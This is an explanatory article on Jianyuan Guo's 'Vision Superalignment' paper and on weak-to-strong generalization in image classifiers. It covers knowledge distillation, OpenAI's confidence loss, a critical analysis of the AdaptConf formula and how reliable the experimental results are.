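# Jianyuan Guo and Weak-to-Strong Generalization for Vision Models

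## Who Jianyuan Guo is and the problem the paper took up

Jianyuan Guo is a computer vision researcher who works mostly on making image-recognition networks small and fast enough for phones, robots and similar devices. Guo's contribution to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is *Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, February 2024). Guo and colleagues asked whether a weak image classifier can usefully supervise a stronger one, and proposed a new training loss for this. Two months earlier, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had asked the same question about language models, as a small-scale stand-in for the problem of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers call that larger problem superalignment. When a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels performs better than the weaker model, they call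 the result weak-to-strong generalization.

### Career and earlier work

Guo's affiliations on the 2024 paper were Huawei Noah's Ark Lab in Beijing and the School of Computer Science at the University of Sydney. Guo and Hanting Chen, also at Huawei, contributed equally, and Yunhe Wang of the same lab is the corresponding author. Chang Xu, the only co-author based solely at Sydney, advised Guo's doctoral thesis there, *Neural Architecture Design and Compression for Efficient Vision Perception* (2025). The thesis covers designing compact networks, training one model for several vision tasks, and compressing large networks into small ones. Guo's profile on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, lists similar interests: efficient architectures, self-supervised learning, and large vision and language models. Guo has since moved to City University of Hong Kong, the affiliation given in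 the 2026 machine learning conference version of *Circle-RoPE* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how models that handle both text and images encode position.

The alignment paper builds on the part of this work that deals with knowledge distillation, a way of training one network on the outputs of another. Usually, engineers have a large, accurate network, the teacher, that needs too much computing power to run on a small device, so they train a compact network, the student, to reproduce its outputs. Bucila and colleagues proposed the idea, and Hinton and colleagues improved it in 2015.

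An image classifier outputs a list of probabilities, one for each class. The full list is a soft label, and the single most probable class is a hard label. A soft label holds more information. If a teacher gives a photograph of a truck a 70% probability of "truck" and 25% of "car", the student receives some information about how trucks resemble cars, which the bare word "truck" would not supply. Hao, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *VanillaKD*, write the standard loss, the quantity that training reduces, as a weighted sum:

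L = α · D_cls(student, true label) + (1 − α) · D_kd(student, teacher)

Here D_cls is an ordinary classification loss such as cross-entropy, which grows as the student gives the true class a lower probability. D_kd measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms, and Hao and colleagues fixed it at 0.5.

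By 2023 researchers had produced many elaborate variants of distillation, and Hao and Guo, the joint first authors of *VanillaKD*, doubted that the variants were worth the trouble. They compared plain distillation with two leading variants, first on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. When a 34-layer network taught an 18-layer one under the older training recipe, plain distillation trailed the better variant by 1.41 percentage points. With longer training and a stronger recipe, the gap shrank to 0.06 points. They then ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training images in 100 classes on which most distillation researchers tested their methods. There the gap did not close, and for one pair of networks it grew from 1.31 points to 2.17, even after ten times as many passes through the data.

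Hao and colleagues described a "small data pitfall", in which a method can clearly outperform others on CIFAR-100 but bring almost no improvement on a large dataset. The warning also applies to Guo's own later work, because much of the evidence in *Vision Superalignment* comes from CIFAR-100.

Guo was second author of another distillation paper the same year, *One-for-All* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which contains an early version of an idea that returns in 2024. *One-for-All* studied teachers and students with different architectures. A convolutional network builds its features from local patterns in an image, while a transformer can relate distant parts directly, so their internal features are quite different. Forcing a student to copy the internal features of a teacher with a different architecture can make the student worse. The team instead attached temporary classifiers at several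 points inside the student and trained each one to match the teacher's final output, which depends less on the architecture.

They also changed the loss so that it depended on the teacher's confidence. In their version of plain distillation, the term that trains the student to predict the true class has the weight 1 + p, where p is the probability the teacher gives that class. Hao and colleagues raised this weight to a power γ of at least 1. With γ = 2, the weight rises from 1.9 to 3.61 when p is 0.9, but only from 1.1 to 1.21 when p is 0.1. The change therefore adds weight mainly to images where the teacher is confidently right.

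However, computing that weight requires knowing the true class. AdaptConf, the loss Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, also adjusts for each image, but it estimates confidence from the two models' predictions, so it can work without true labels.

### OpenAI turns the roles around

Ordinary distillation depends heavily on a good teacher. In one of the *VanillaKD* experiments, the teacher scored 88.39% on ImageNet, and the student reached 80.89% when it trained on both the true labels and the teacher's soft labels. When Hao and colleagues dropped the true labels, the student still reached 80.87%. A teacher that accurate can more or less replace the true labels. Weak-to-strong generalization concerns the case where the teacher is worse than its student.

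Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) took up a practical problem in supervising language models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The main method for aligning these models then was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. The OpenAI team gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, where no human rater could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Human supervision of a superhuman model would therefore be weak, and nobody can yet observe directly how such a model would respond to it. So the team replaced the human with a small model as the supervisor.

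Their procedure has three steps.

1. Train a small model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor, the teacher. Then have it label a held-out set of examples, ones that it did not train on.
2. Train a strong pretrained model on those weak labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the strong model can do on the task with good supervision.

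The held-out set matters because a model often does better on examples it has already seen. When the supervisor labels new examples, it makes mistakes at roughly its usual rate.

Training rewards the student for agreeing with its teacher, errors included, so it isn't obvious that the student should ever beat the teacher. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should end up imitating the supervisor perfectly and do no better. They argue that a strong student may still improve on its supervisor because pretraining on a large amount of other data has already given it representations that suit the task. The weak labels then need only indicate which task is wanted, drawing out an ability the student already has.

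Other researchers had already trained students at least as capable as their teachers. Furlanello and colleagues did this in 2018 with networks of equal size, and Xie and colleagues in 2020 with additional unlabelled images. The OpenAI team noted that, unlike the students in its own setting, these started from random weights and had access to true labels. Many of the experiments in Guo's paper also give the student true labels, and some of its students start from scratch. The experiments with true labels test whether a weak teacher adds anything useful to good labels, which is a less demanding question than whether the student can learn well from weak labels alone.

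### Measuring how much of the gap a student closes

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (strong ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the student performs as well as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means training on weak labels worked as well as training on true ones. PGR is negative if the student performs worse than the teacher. When the teacher is already close to the ceiling, the denominator is small, so a slight change in the student's performance can change PGR a lot.

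The team's main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language classification datasets, a GPT-4 student simply trained on the labels of a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. The team then added an auxiliary confidence loss, which partly rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

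But the gains were uneven. On chess puzzles, plain training recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. In reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This poor result mattered because reward models are a central part of training with human feedback. The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training for the smaller students, and on some datasets it helped little or did harm when teacher and student were close in size. That was a reason to test it carefully on image classifiers, since a typical distillation test often pairs a teacher and student of similar size from the same family of networks.

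Burns and colleagues also measured how closely students copied their supervisors. With plain training, a student often agreed with its supervisor on a larger share of examples than the supervisor got right, so it must have been copying some of the errors. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy on the true labels peaked raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. This method can't be used in practice because it needs the true labels, but the result suggests that students first become more accurate than the weak labels and later learn the labels' errors. The confidence loss reduced the copying. Larger students also copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which surprised the team because larger models have more capacity to fit the labels they receive.

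OpenAI had also tried the idea on images, in an experiment that takes up less than a page of the paper's appendix. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled images from the ImageNet validation set. The students used DINO models, which had learned to represent images without training on class labels. The team froze each DINO network and trained only a linear probe, a single layer that maps the network's features to classes. They trained the probe on 40,000 of the images and tested it on the other 10,000.

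AlexNet scored 56.6%, so more than four in ten of its labels were wrong. A probe on a DINO vision transformer called ViT-B/8 reached 74.9% when it trained on true labels, which is the strong ceiling. With AlexNet's labels the same kind of probe reached 64.2%. The student therefore gained 7.6 points over its teacher, out of a possible 18.3:

PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 41.5%

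The other student, a probe on a DINO version of the convolutional network ResNet-50, had a ceiling of 63.7% and reached 60.7% on AlexNet's labels. Burns and colleagues report a PGR of 57.8% for it. That is higher than the transformer's PGR, even though the ResNet-50 gained only 4.1 points over AlexNet and finished 3.5 points behind the transformer. Its ceiling was lower, so a smaller gain covered more of the distance from AlexNet to that ceiling. PGR is a good way to measure how well weak labels draw out what a given model can do, but it doesn't reliably show which model is best to use.

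The image experiment is cleaner evidence about supervision than it looks, because a linear probe can only combine features that the frozen network already computes. Much of the improvement over AlexNet must therefore come from what DINO learned in pretraining, as the OpenAI team's argument from pretraining would predict. But the test was small, with one supervisor, two students and one dataset, and it did not show whether the effect would hold when the whole student network trains on the weak labels and can change its features to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Guo and colleagues tested this by training whole networks on several datasets, and they compared OpenAI's confidence loss with one of their own.

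## What the paper argues and how its loss works

Guo and colleagues chose vision partly because image classifiers passed human accuracy on ImageNet as early as 2015, well before language models could outscore the average person in exams. Vision researchers have therefore worked with models that outperform people for longer than most, which makes their field a natural place to study how a weaker party can supervise a stronger one. The team started with classification because it allows controlled experiments, and hoped the lessons would carry over to harder vision tasks.

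But the 2015 milestone differs somewhat from the problem OpenAI described, which concerned outputs that people can't check. People wrote the ImageNet labels, so they can still check the answers of a network that matches those labels more often than a typical person does.

Guo and colleagues argue that a weak teacher's labels contain many errors but also a lot of correct information, and that a strong student can benefit from them if the training method weighs them sensibly. The student's own predictions are a second source of labels, often better than the teacher's but also fallible. Without true labels, nobody can check directly which of the two is right about a given image, so they propose using confidence as a guide to which label is more likely to be correct.

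Evidence from other work suggests that this can work, but not always. Burns and colleagues tried a simple version, training the student only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they reached about 70% to 80%. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a more elaborate filter for language models. A small network learns from examples with known answers to predict whether a weak label is correct, using the teacher's internal representations as input. The student then trains only on the highest-scoring labels. Guo and colleagues instead keep every image and change how much each label counts.

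### Superalignment and vision foundation models

*Vision Superalignment* describes the aim of superalignment as aligning superhuman models in a way that "maximizes their learning from human input". Burns and colleagues had instead asked how weak supervisors could control models much smarter than themselves. Both teams measure accuracy, but if the aim is control, accuracy is only a proxy for whether the model does what its supervisors intend. Higher accuracy is success in itself if the aim is to learn as much as possible from a weak source, and it then makes sense to add a weak teacher even to training that already has true labels.

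For their vision foundation models, Guo and colleagues chose backbones pretrained on ImageNet, a more ordinary option than the others they considered. A foundation model is generally one that researchers pretrain broadly and then adapt to many tasks. A backbone is the main body of a network, which turns an image into features that a smaller output layer can use. The other options were models that link images with text, models that generate images, and general-purpose models such as Segment Anything, which can outline objects in an image without training for that particular task.

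They justify this choice by noting that fine-tuned backbones reach leading accuracy in classification, object detection and segmentation, that researchers have developed many pretraining methods for them, and that they often serve as the image-processing branch of models that handle both images and text. These are good practical reasons, but the definition is modest. OpenAI's explanation of weak-to-strong generalization relies on abilities that the student gained in pretraining, and a network trained only on ImageNet has had less opportunity to gain them than one with much broader training. Strictly, the definition also excludes the students in the paper that start from random weights.

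### OpenAI's confidence loss

The starting point for the new method is OpenAI's auxiliary confidence loss, which Guo and colleagues call AugConf. For an image x, they write it as:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f_hard(x))

Here f(x) is the strong student's list of class probabilities, f_w(x) is the weak teacher's soft label, and f_hard(x) is the student's own hard label. CE is cross-entropy, with the second item in the brackets as the target. The first term trains the student to match its teacher, as in ordinary distillation. The second trains it to become more confident in its current prediction, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

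Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn what the teacher intended without learning its mistakes. They point out that the two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with the target (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f_hard(x). Suppose the teacher gives a photograph 70% for "truck", 20% for "car" and 10% for everything else, while the student's top class is "car". With α = 0.5, the target becomes 35% truck, 60% car and 5% everything else, so training pushes the student towards "car", against the teacher's best guess.

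This happens because an α of 0.5 puts at least half of the target on the student's own class. OpenAI used 0.75 for its largest students and 0.5 for the others, so a student's prediction could outweigh its teacher's label on any example. That would be risky early in training, when the student's predictions may be little better than chance. OpenAI therefore started α at 0 and raised it steadily to its final value over the first 20% of training.

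The original loss also has a threshold. OpenAI's language tasks had two classes of roughly equal size, and the team set the cut-off for a "yes" so that exactly half of each batch fell above it. This stops the student from drifting towards giving every example the same answer. The balancing usually made little difference, but it helped significantly in a few settings. Burns and colleagues warn that balancing is practical only with few classes, which may be why Guo and colleagues leave it out and take the student's top class instead. Their statement of the loss also omits the warm-up.

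They object that OpenAI's loss applies one value of α to every image, although the student may be certain about one image and unsure about another. Researchers must also tune α by hand, and the best value varies between settings. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) contains a similar complaint, that the warm-up needs careful tuning.

### The adaptive weight

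AdaptConf keeps both terms but replaces the fixed α with a weight β(x), which the method calculates separately for each image:

L = (1 − β(x)) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + β(x) · CE(f(x), f_hard(x))

β(x) = exp(CE(f(x), f_hard(x))) / [exp(CE(f(x), f_hard(x))) + exp(CE(f(x), f_w,hard(x)))]

The only new symbol is f_w,hard(x), the teacher's hard label. Guo and colleagues explain that a model is confident when its soft label is close to its hard label. The weight should then help the student rely on its own prediction when that prediction deserves priority, and on the teacher's otherwise.

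The printed formula does something else. Let p_s be the probability that the student gives to its own top class, and p_w the probability that the student gives to the teacher's top class. Cross-entropy against a hard label is just the negative logarithm of the probability on that class, so CE(f(x), f_hard(x)) = −log p_s, and its exponential is 1/p_s. In the same way, the exponential of the other cross-entropy is 1/p_w. Substituting these gives:

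β = (1/p_s) / (1/p_s + 1/p_w) = p_w / (p_w + p_s)

Since p_s is the probability of the student's top class, p_w cannot exceed it, and β cannot exceed one half. When the student is confident that the teacher is wrong, p_s is large and p_w is small, so β falls towards zero. The student's own prediction therefore gets the least weight in the cases where, according to the paper's explanation, it should get the most. The table gives β for three images, and what it would be with the other exponential, exp(CE(f(x), f_w,hard(x))), in the numerator.

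| Case | p_s | p_w | β as printed | β with the numerator swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models choose the same class | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Student leans slightly against the teacher | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Student confidently disagrees | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The swapped version matches the paper's explanation much better, since a confident student gets a weight of 0.95 on its own prediction. Putting a minus sign in front of each cross-entropy would have the same effect, so the mismatch could be a small slip in writing out the equation. But the swapped weight never falls below one half, so it cannot favor the teacher. The explanation requires a weight that can favor either the student or the teacher, and neither version allows that.

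β also doesn't depend on the teacher's confidence, because its formula uses only the teacher's hard label. A teacher that is 51% sure produces the same weight as one that is 99% sure, although the soft label in the first term still reflects the difference. The *Bregman* paper instead uses a loss that changes form according to the teacher's confidence. On a dataset about harmless chatbot answers, that loss did slightly better than OpenAI's, for example 94.8% against 94.5% with GPT-2 Large as the student.

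All of this follows from the printed equation, but the experiments may have used different code. Guo and colleagues name a public repository, ggjy/vision_weak_to_strong, that should show which loss they used, but searches for it found nothing. The printed equation may also be incomplete. The paper's appendix lists a "threshold" of 8 or 0.25 for the two stages of the few-shot experiments and 0.5 for the noisy-label ones, yet the printed loss has no threshold. A value of 8 can't be a cut-off on a probability, so it might be a temperature under another name or part of a step that the equation omits.

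The direction of the printed weight may be deliberate. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) uses a similar ratio, which gives the confidence term more weight when the student's predictions are more uncertain. Its stated purpose is also to reinforce the student's confident predictions, particularly where they differ from the weak labels. Adding this loss barely changed the rank correlation with human scores on familiar types of video, from 0.858 to 0.857, but the paper reports clear gains on unfamiliar types.

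### What the printed loss would teach a student

If Guo and colleagues ran the formula as printed, AdaptConf is mostly ordinary distillation with an extra step when the two models agree on an image. In that case β is 0.5, and the target is halfway between the teacher's soft label and complete certainty. For example, if both models choose "truck" and the teacher gives it 70%, the new target is 85%, and the probabilities of all other classes are halved.

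When the student confidently disagrees with the teacher, the loss still trains it mostly towards the teacher's prediction. In the earlier photograph, the teacher gives 70% truck and 20% car. If the student gives 90% car and 5% truck, β is 0.05 and the target is about 66% truck and 24% car, close to the teacher's prediction. A hesitant student has more influence on the target. If it gives 40% car and 30% truck, β is 0.43 and the target becomes 40% truck and 54% car, so training pushes the student towards its own slight preference. It seems odd to let a student overrule its teacher when it is nearly undecided but not when it is sure.

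The equation doesn't specify whether training treats β as a fixed number for each image or also adjusts the student to change β. The second option would strengthen the pull towards the teacher. The student's loss against its own top class is never larger than its loss against the teacher's soft label, so raising β lowers the total loss, and training would raise β by giving the teacher's class more probability relative to the student's own top class.

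Even so, sharpening could help. Two models that agree are more likely to be right than one model alone, as long as they don't make the same mistakes, so a firmer target on those images is reasonable. There is also evidence that copying all of a weak teacher's probabilities can harm the student. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* that the small probabilities a weak teacher gives to unlikely classes are often noise. They reversed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which makes the student concentrate on the teacher's most confident predictions. This produced a better student than the usual direction in all 12 of their GPT-2 comparisons on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Sharpening the agreed labels removes some of the same noise.

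OpenAI had tried a similar method, the product confidence loss, in which the target for each class is proportional to the teacher's probability multiplied by the student's. This favours classes to which both models give high probability. In early experiments on two language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that it consistently beat plain training but did much worse than their main confidence loss, which, unlike the product loss, lets a confident student override its teacher's labels.

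Following the teacher should do the most harm when the teacher is very weak, and a test outside vision fits that pattern. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) compared Guo's loss with plain training and OpenAI's loss, using a language model with 14 billion parameters and three question-answering tasks. With GPT-2 as the teacher, Guo's loss did worse than plain training on all three. On science questions, where GPT-2 scored 64.7%, the student reached 74.0% with Guo's loss, 77.9% with plain training and 82.2% with OpenAI's loss. With a better teacher, which scored 83.8% on the same questions, the student reached 89.6% with Guo's loss, 88.1% with plain training and 89.5% with OpenAI's loss. Guo's loss also beat plain training on one of the other two tasks with the better teacher. However, Lang and colleagues do not say which form of the weight they used, so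 their results can't show whether the printed direction caused the poor results with GPT-2.

### The tests of temperature and of the weight itself

Guo and colleagues ran two further analyses to support the adaptive weight. In one, they varied α in OpenAI's loss from 0.1 to 0.9, and a temperature T in AdaptConf from 0.1 to 8. Temperature divides a network's raw scores before they become probabilities, so a higher T makes the probabilities more even. Accuracy varied more with α than with T, and AdaptConf had the higher average accuracy, so the team concluded that AdaptConf is more robust.

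The comparison is uneven. Changing α from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the balance on every image, whereas under the printed formula T has no effect on β when the two models agree, and can only move it between 0 and 0.5 when they disagree. For the student at 90% against 5%, β is practically zero at T = 0.1, 0.05 at T = 1 and 0.41 at T = 8. AdaptConf's results would therefore vary less even if its way of measuring confidence were no better. A method that needs less tuning is still useful, particularly where there are no true labels to tune against, but the test is weak evidence about whether β picks out the right labels.

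For the other analysis, the team calculated β for the validation images at four points in a student's training on CIFAR-100. The share of images with β = 0.5 grew during training and was larger at higher temperatures. Guo and colleagues interpret the growth as a sign that the student was improving and coming to match the teacher's correct classifications.

By the formula, though, β is exactly 0.5 whenever the two models choose the same class, whether or not that class is correct. The same is true of the swapped version, so we can't tell from the result which one the team used. Changing T never changes a model's top class, so the effect of temperature suggests that the count also includes images with β close to 0.5. The analysis mainly measures agreement, which Burns and colleagues treated as a possible warning sign. In a few of the settings where their confidence loss worked best, the student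 was right more often than it agreed with its supervisor. The teacher in Guo's analysis, a small network called ShuffleNet-V1, scored 72.4%, so any agreement above that share would include copied mistakes.

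## What the experiments found with and without true labels

In most of their experiments, Guo and colleagues trained the student on both the true labels and the weak teacher's predictions. For seven pairs of teacher and student, they also trained the student on the teacher's predictions alone, and only these experiments address OpenAI's question.

### Adding a weak teacher to the true labels

When true labels were available, the baseline was the same student trained on them without a teacher. AdaptConf beat this baseline in all 11 teacher-student pairs tested on CIFAR-100, by 0.55 to 2.06 percentage points. The largest gain was for a 110-layer ResNet, which scored 74.80% without a teacher and 76.86% with a 32-layer teacher that scored only 71.72% itself.

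The gains were smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, as the "small data pitfall" would predict, although the networks and training recipes differed too. A ResNet-50 went from 76.22% to 76.94% with a MobileNet-V1 teacher, and a ResNet-34 went from 73.47% to 74.16% with a ResNet-18 teacher. The strongest student was a ViT-B transformer pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures by reconstructing hidden parts of them. It reached 83.53% when fine-tuned on true labels alone, and 83.86% when a ResNet-50 teacher (80.36%) was added. The same kind of transformer improved from 75.28% to 76.03% on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs.

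A worse model can add something even to correct labels. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (Zheng and Yang, 2024) discusses one explanation, that distillation at a temperature of 1 works like label smoothing. Label smoothing moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes so that the network doesn't become overconfident. A teacher's soft labels similarly shift probability, but by a different amount for each image, which could help a student that is already more accurate than the teacher. Guo's recipe for the ResNets on ImageNet already included label smoothing, while the one for CIFAR-100 doesn't list it, which might partly explain why the ImageNet gains were smaller.

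The paper has no control in which a student trains on true labels and its own confident predictions without a teacher, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the teacher.

There is some evidence that including the student's own predictions in the loss helps. When a MobileNet-V2 (66.85%) taught a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, plain knowledge distillation lowered the student's accuracy from 80.43% to 78.64%, even though the student also had the true labels. OpenAI's loss raised it to 80.75% and AdaptConf to 80.98%. Guo and colleagues suggest that these two losses worked better because both include the student's predictions, which offset a poor teacher's errors. FitNet, an older method that trains the student to copy the teacher's internal features, gave worse results than training without a teacher in 10 of the 11 pairs.

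Plain distillation improved the student by an average of 0.43 points across the 11 pairs, OpenAI's loss by 0.96 and AdaptConf by 1.24. OpenAI's existing loss therefore achieved about three quarters of AdaptConf's gain.

### Training on the weak teacher's labels alone

Even without true labels, every student outperformed its teacher, so the effect OpenAI found with frozen image networks also appears when the whole student trains on the weak labels.

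Guo and colleagues report these results as gains over the teacher and do not give the PGR, the share of the gap between the teacher and the strong ceiling that the student closes. Their accuracies are enough to calculate it, with the student's accuracy when trained on true labels as the ceiling. The first five rows are for CIFAR-100, and all accuracies are percentages.

| Teacher → student | Teacher | Student with AdaptConf | Strong ceiling | PGR, plain KD | PGR, OpenAI's loss | PGR, AdaptConf |
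|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1 → WRN-40-2 | 72.40 | 76.66 | 77.20 | 84% | 83% | 89% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 → ResNet32×4 | 74.44 | 79.04 | 79.90 | 70% | 80% | 84% |
| ShuffleNet-V1 → ResNet32×4 | 72.40 | 78.48 | 79.90 | 74% | 78% | 81% |
| MobileNet-V2 → VGG13 | 66.85 | 72.93 | 75.26 | 63% | 67% | 72% |
| MobileNet-V2 → ResNet-50 | 66.85 | 74.67 | 80.43 | 48% | 56% | 58% |
| ResNet-50 → ViT-B (ImageNet) | 80.36 | 82.51 | 83.53 | 62% | 64% | 68% |
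| ResNet-101 → ViT-B (iNaturalist) | 67.42 | 71.99 | 75.28 | 53% | 55% | 58% |

The average PGR is 65% for plain distillation, 69% for OpenAI's loss and 73% for AdaptConf. Plain distillation, the simplest method, therefore achieves most of the recovery, and AdaptConf adds about 8 percentage points.

On CIFAR-100, PGR falls steadily as the gap between the teacher and the ceiling grows. AdaptConf recovers 89% of a 4.80-point gap for the first pair, but 58% of a 13.58-point gap for MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 student gained the most over its teacher, 7.82 points, but also finished furthest from its ceiling. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the networks differ in other ways, but the pattern is discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise a model far stronger than its teacher.

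The ImageNet row is hard to compare with OpenAI's own ViT-B result, a lower PGR of 41.5%, because OpenAI's teacher classified 56.6% of images correctly and Guo's classified 80.36%. Guo's teacher was only 3.17 points below the ceiling, so a change of 0.1 points in accuracy moves PGR by about 3 percentage points. AdaptConf's PGR in that row was 68%, against 64% for OpenAI's loss, but its accuracy was only 0.13 points higher.

 

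All of these PGR figures may also be too high. Burns and colleagues generated their weak labels on held-out examples, but Guo and colleagues do not describe a held-out set. They adapted the set-up of earlier distillation papers, in which teacher and student normally train on the same images. If they kept that arrangement, the teacher had trained on the true label of every image it labelled for the student. Its predictions on those images would be more accurate than its validation score, and would pass some of the information in the true labels to the student. The PGR would then overstate how well a student learns from a teacher that really is wrong on a quarter or a third of its labels.

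The paper's results don't support its claim that the two confidence losses improve more on other distillation methods when there are no true labels, which it gives as a reason the losses are especially suitable for that setting. Across the five CIFAR-100 pairs that appear in both conditions, AdaptConf beat plain distillation by an average of 1.12 points with true labels and 0.74 points without them. OpenAI's loss beat it by an average of 0.80 points with true labels and 0.47 without them, though for one pair it did slightly worse than plain distillation in both conditions.

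### Does the method beat training on the whole dataset?

The abstract calls the results "striking" and says the approach "surpasses the outcomes of fine-tuning strong models with whole datasets". A reader who knows OpenAI's study could easily take this to mean that weak supervision alone beat full supervision, a PGR above 100%.

In all seven tests with the teacher's labels alone, the students finished below their ceilings, by between 0.54 and 5.76 points. On ImageNet, for example, the ViT-B reached 82.51% with weak labels and 83.53% with true ones. Students normally fall short in this way, and Lang and colleagues treat the strong ceiling as the upper bound for a student that has only weak labels.

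The claim is correct when students also have true labels. With AdaptConf, these students beat the true-label baseline in all 11 CIFAR-100 pairs, both ImageNet pairs and both transformer tests. Like the baseline, they trained on the whole dataset, but they also had a teacher. The results show that a weak teacher can usefully supplement good labels, which is worth knowing for ordinary image classification. They don't show that weak supervision can replace good labels.

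The same sentence of the abstract claims that the approach exceeds the benchmarks set by "strong-to-strong generalization", the paper's term for distillation between models of equal size. None of the paper's result tables includes a teacher of the same size as its student, so the paper does not test that claim directly.

### Few-shot learning and noisy labels

In few-shot learning, a model learns to recognise new classes from very few examples. The team used miniImageNet, which has 100 classes of 600 small images each. In each test, the model sorted images into five classes after seeing one or five labelled images of each class. The student was a 36-layer ResNet.

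In the first stage of training, ordinary classification, the student scored 60.91% with one example per class and 79.01% with five. AdaptConf raised these scores to 61.50% and 79.52% with a 12-layer teacher, and to 62.29% and 79.96% with an 18-layer one. These are gains of 0.51 to 1.38 points, but the paper reports gains of 2.59 to 3.38. The reported gains are too high by 2.00 points in both one-example tests and 2.16 in both five-example tests, so the team may have calculated them from a different baseline.

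The second stage, meta-learning, trains the model on many small few-shot tasks of the same kind. In this stage, the student scored 65.08% without a teacher. Two of the four teachers had gone through only the first stage and were clearly weaker, at 59.20% and 60.63%. AdaptConf still improved the student by 0.30 and 0.66 points with these teachers, respectively.

The other two teachers had completed the second stage and scored 65.26% and 66.51%. They were smaller than the student but more accurate, so these tests are closer to ordinary distillation than to weak-to-strong generalization. With the 66.51% teacher, the student reached 65.95%, above its baseline but below its teacher. AdaptConf had almost no advantage over plain distillation. The two methods tied at 66.08% in one test and differed by 0.02 points in the other.

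For the noisy-label experiments, the team corrupted some of the training labels in CIFAR-100 and in CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. Symmetric noise replaced 20% of the labels at random. Asymmetric noise, at a rate of 40%, swapped labels for those of similar classes, such as "truck" for "automobile". An 18-layer network then taught a 34-layer one.

On CIFAR-10, AdaptConf did not improve top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is correct. The student scored 93.69% under asymmetric noise and 96.13% under symmetric noise, with or without AdaptConf. Such exact matches are a little surprising for averages over separate training runs. OpenAI's loss scored about a point below the baseline in each setting, a drop that AdaptConf avoided. On CIFAR-100, AdaptConf raised accuracy by 0.81 points under asymmetric noise and 0.44 under symmetric noise.

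Random label noise is also a poor imitation of a weak supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues point out that a weak model's errors depend on the example, which makes them much harder to correct than errors spread evenly over the data. Asymmetric noise is somewhat closer because it confuses similar classes, but it doesn't concentrate errors on the images that are hardest to recognise.

### How reliable is the lead over OpenAI's loss?

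AdaptConf usually beats OpenAI's loss by only 0.1 to 0.5 points. Its lead averages 0.28 points over the 11 CIFAR-100 pairs with true labels and 0.25 points over the seven tests without them. On the 10,000 validation images of CIFAR-100, a lead of 0.25 points means 25 more correct answers.

Differences of this size can arise by chance, because a network's final accuracy depends partly on its random starting weights and the order of the training images. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), one network trained on CIFAR-10 with 500 random seeds reached about 90.5% accuracy as often as about 91.0%. Zheng and Yang report between-run standard deviations of roughly 0.04 to 0.39 points for distillation on CIFAR-100 with networks from the same families as Guo's.

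Guo and colleagues averaged three runs for the CIFAR-100, few-shot and noisy-label experiments, which reduces run-to-run variation but doesn't remove it. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard deviation of about 0.24 points, nearly as large as the typical lead. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the same lead is about three times that of the difference, and much more convincing. The paper gives no standard deviations to show which case applies. One few-shot table has a caption referring to a 95% confidence interval but doesn't include the interval, and the main ImageNet and transformer tables don't give the number of runs.

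AdaptConf has higher top-1 accuracy than OpenAI's loss in all 34 of the paper's comparisons between them, counting the few-shot tests. This consistency is the best evidence that the difference is real. The comparisons aren't independent, since many share a teacher or a student, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce the same result in every one.

However, more careful tuning could give AdaptConf a small lead everywhere even if it is not a better method. The team reports most results on validation images and does not describe a separate set for choosing settings such as α and the temperature. It also does not state which α it used for OpenAI's loss in the main tables. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) later reported an ImageNet test with weak labels only, in which OpenAI's loss was slightly ahead of AdaptConf over ten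 runs.

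## What the results say about supervising stronger models

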